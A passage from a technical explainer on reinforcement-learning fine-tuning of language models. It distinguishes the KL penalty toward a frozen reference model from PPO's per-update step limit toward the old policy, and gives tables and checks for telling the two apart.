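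Hugging Face's TRL logs both KLs, so a developer can easily watch the wrong one. Suppose the developer wants to stop training when the policy is 10 nats from the starting model, in the run where each update has a KL of 0.00001 nats and all the updates point the same way. The KL from the starting model reaches 10 nats at update 1,000, but a developer watching the KL from the old policy would see 0.00001 throughout and never stop the run.

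The reverse mistake ends a run too soon. Some PPO programs stop training on a batch once the KL from the old policy passes a small threshold. If a programmer set that threshold at 0.01 nats but measured the KL from the reference, the check would trigger at update 32 and then block nearly all further training.

### Results described as "no KL"

Wang and colleagues cite work in which "vanilla PPO" improved reasoning "without any KL regularization". As with "KL-free" recipes, the phrase means only that there was no reference penalty. Other results that a reader might file under the same label removed something else:

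| Result | What the developers removed or weakened | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla PPO for reasoning, cited by Wang and colleagues | Reference penalty | PPO's limit on each update |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO with β = 0 | Penalty toward the policy that generated the samples | Clipping |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO without clipping | Clipping | Reference penalty |
| Vassoyan and colleagues, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* | Part of the reference penalty, on uncertain tokens | The rest of the reference penalty |

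The second result was a collapse and the other three were successes. The four results come from tests of different changes, so the collapse is no evidence that reasoning models need a reference penalty. Treating them as tests of the same change would make the evidence on KL look mixed.

### Where the two really do overlap

The confusion is partly understandable because, in a finite run, each restraint affects the quantity the other controls. Gao and colleagues noted that PPO's step limit slows drift from the initial model, and a reference penalty also shortens steps. In the toy case with η = 1, adding a reference penalty of β = 1 cuts the KL of the first update from 0.252 to 0.052 nats.

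A smaller clip range can reduce drift in a run of a given length, and a larger β can make updates smaller. But the reduction in drift may not last if training continues, and a larger β does not reliably prevent a single batch from producing a very large update.

### How to identify a KL term

Three questions are enough to classify a KL in a paper or a program:

1. **Which model is the second one**, the one being compared with the model in training? The order of the arguments doesn't matter, and neither does the symbol.
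2. **When does the program refresh that model?** A reference stays frozen for the whole run, while an old policy changes at every iteration.
3. **Does the term vanish at the start of each update?** A step limit does, in both value and slope. A reference penalty generally doesn't once the policy has moved.

| Term | Second model | Refreshed | Vanishes at the start of each update? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
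| β·KL in *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* | Old policy | Every iteration | Yes | Step limit |
| α·KL in Vassoyan and colleagues | Pretrained model, written π_θold | Never | No | Reference penalty |
| "Trust region" in Wang and colleagues | Starting model | Never | No | Budget form of the reference penalty |
| KL to the "fixed reference policy" in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, with the old policy as the reference | Old policy | Every iteration | Yes | Step limit |
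| KL to a reference that developers reset every K updates | Earlier copy of the policy | Every K updates | Only just after a reset | Reference penalty between resets, step limit over the whole run |

Printing the log-ratio for each sampled token before the first gradient step on a batch answers the third question for a given program. The check needs the second batch or a later one, because both log-ratios are zero on the first. On later batches, the log-ratio to the old policy should still be zero at that point, apart from small numerical differences, but the log-ratio to the reference should not be.
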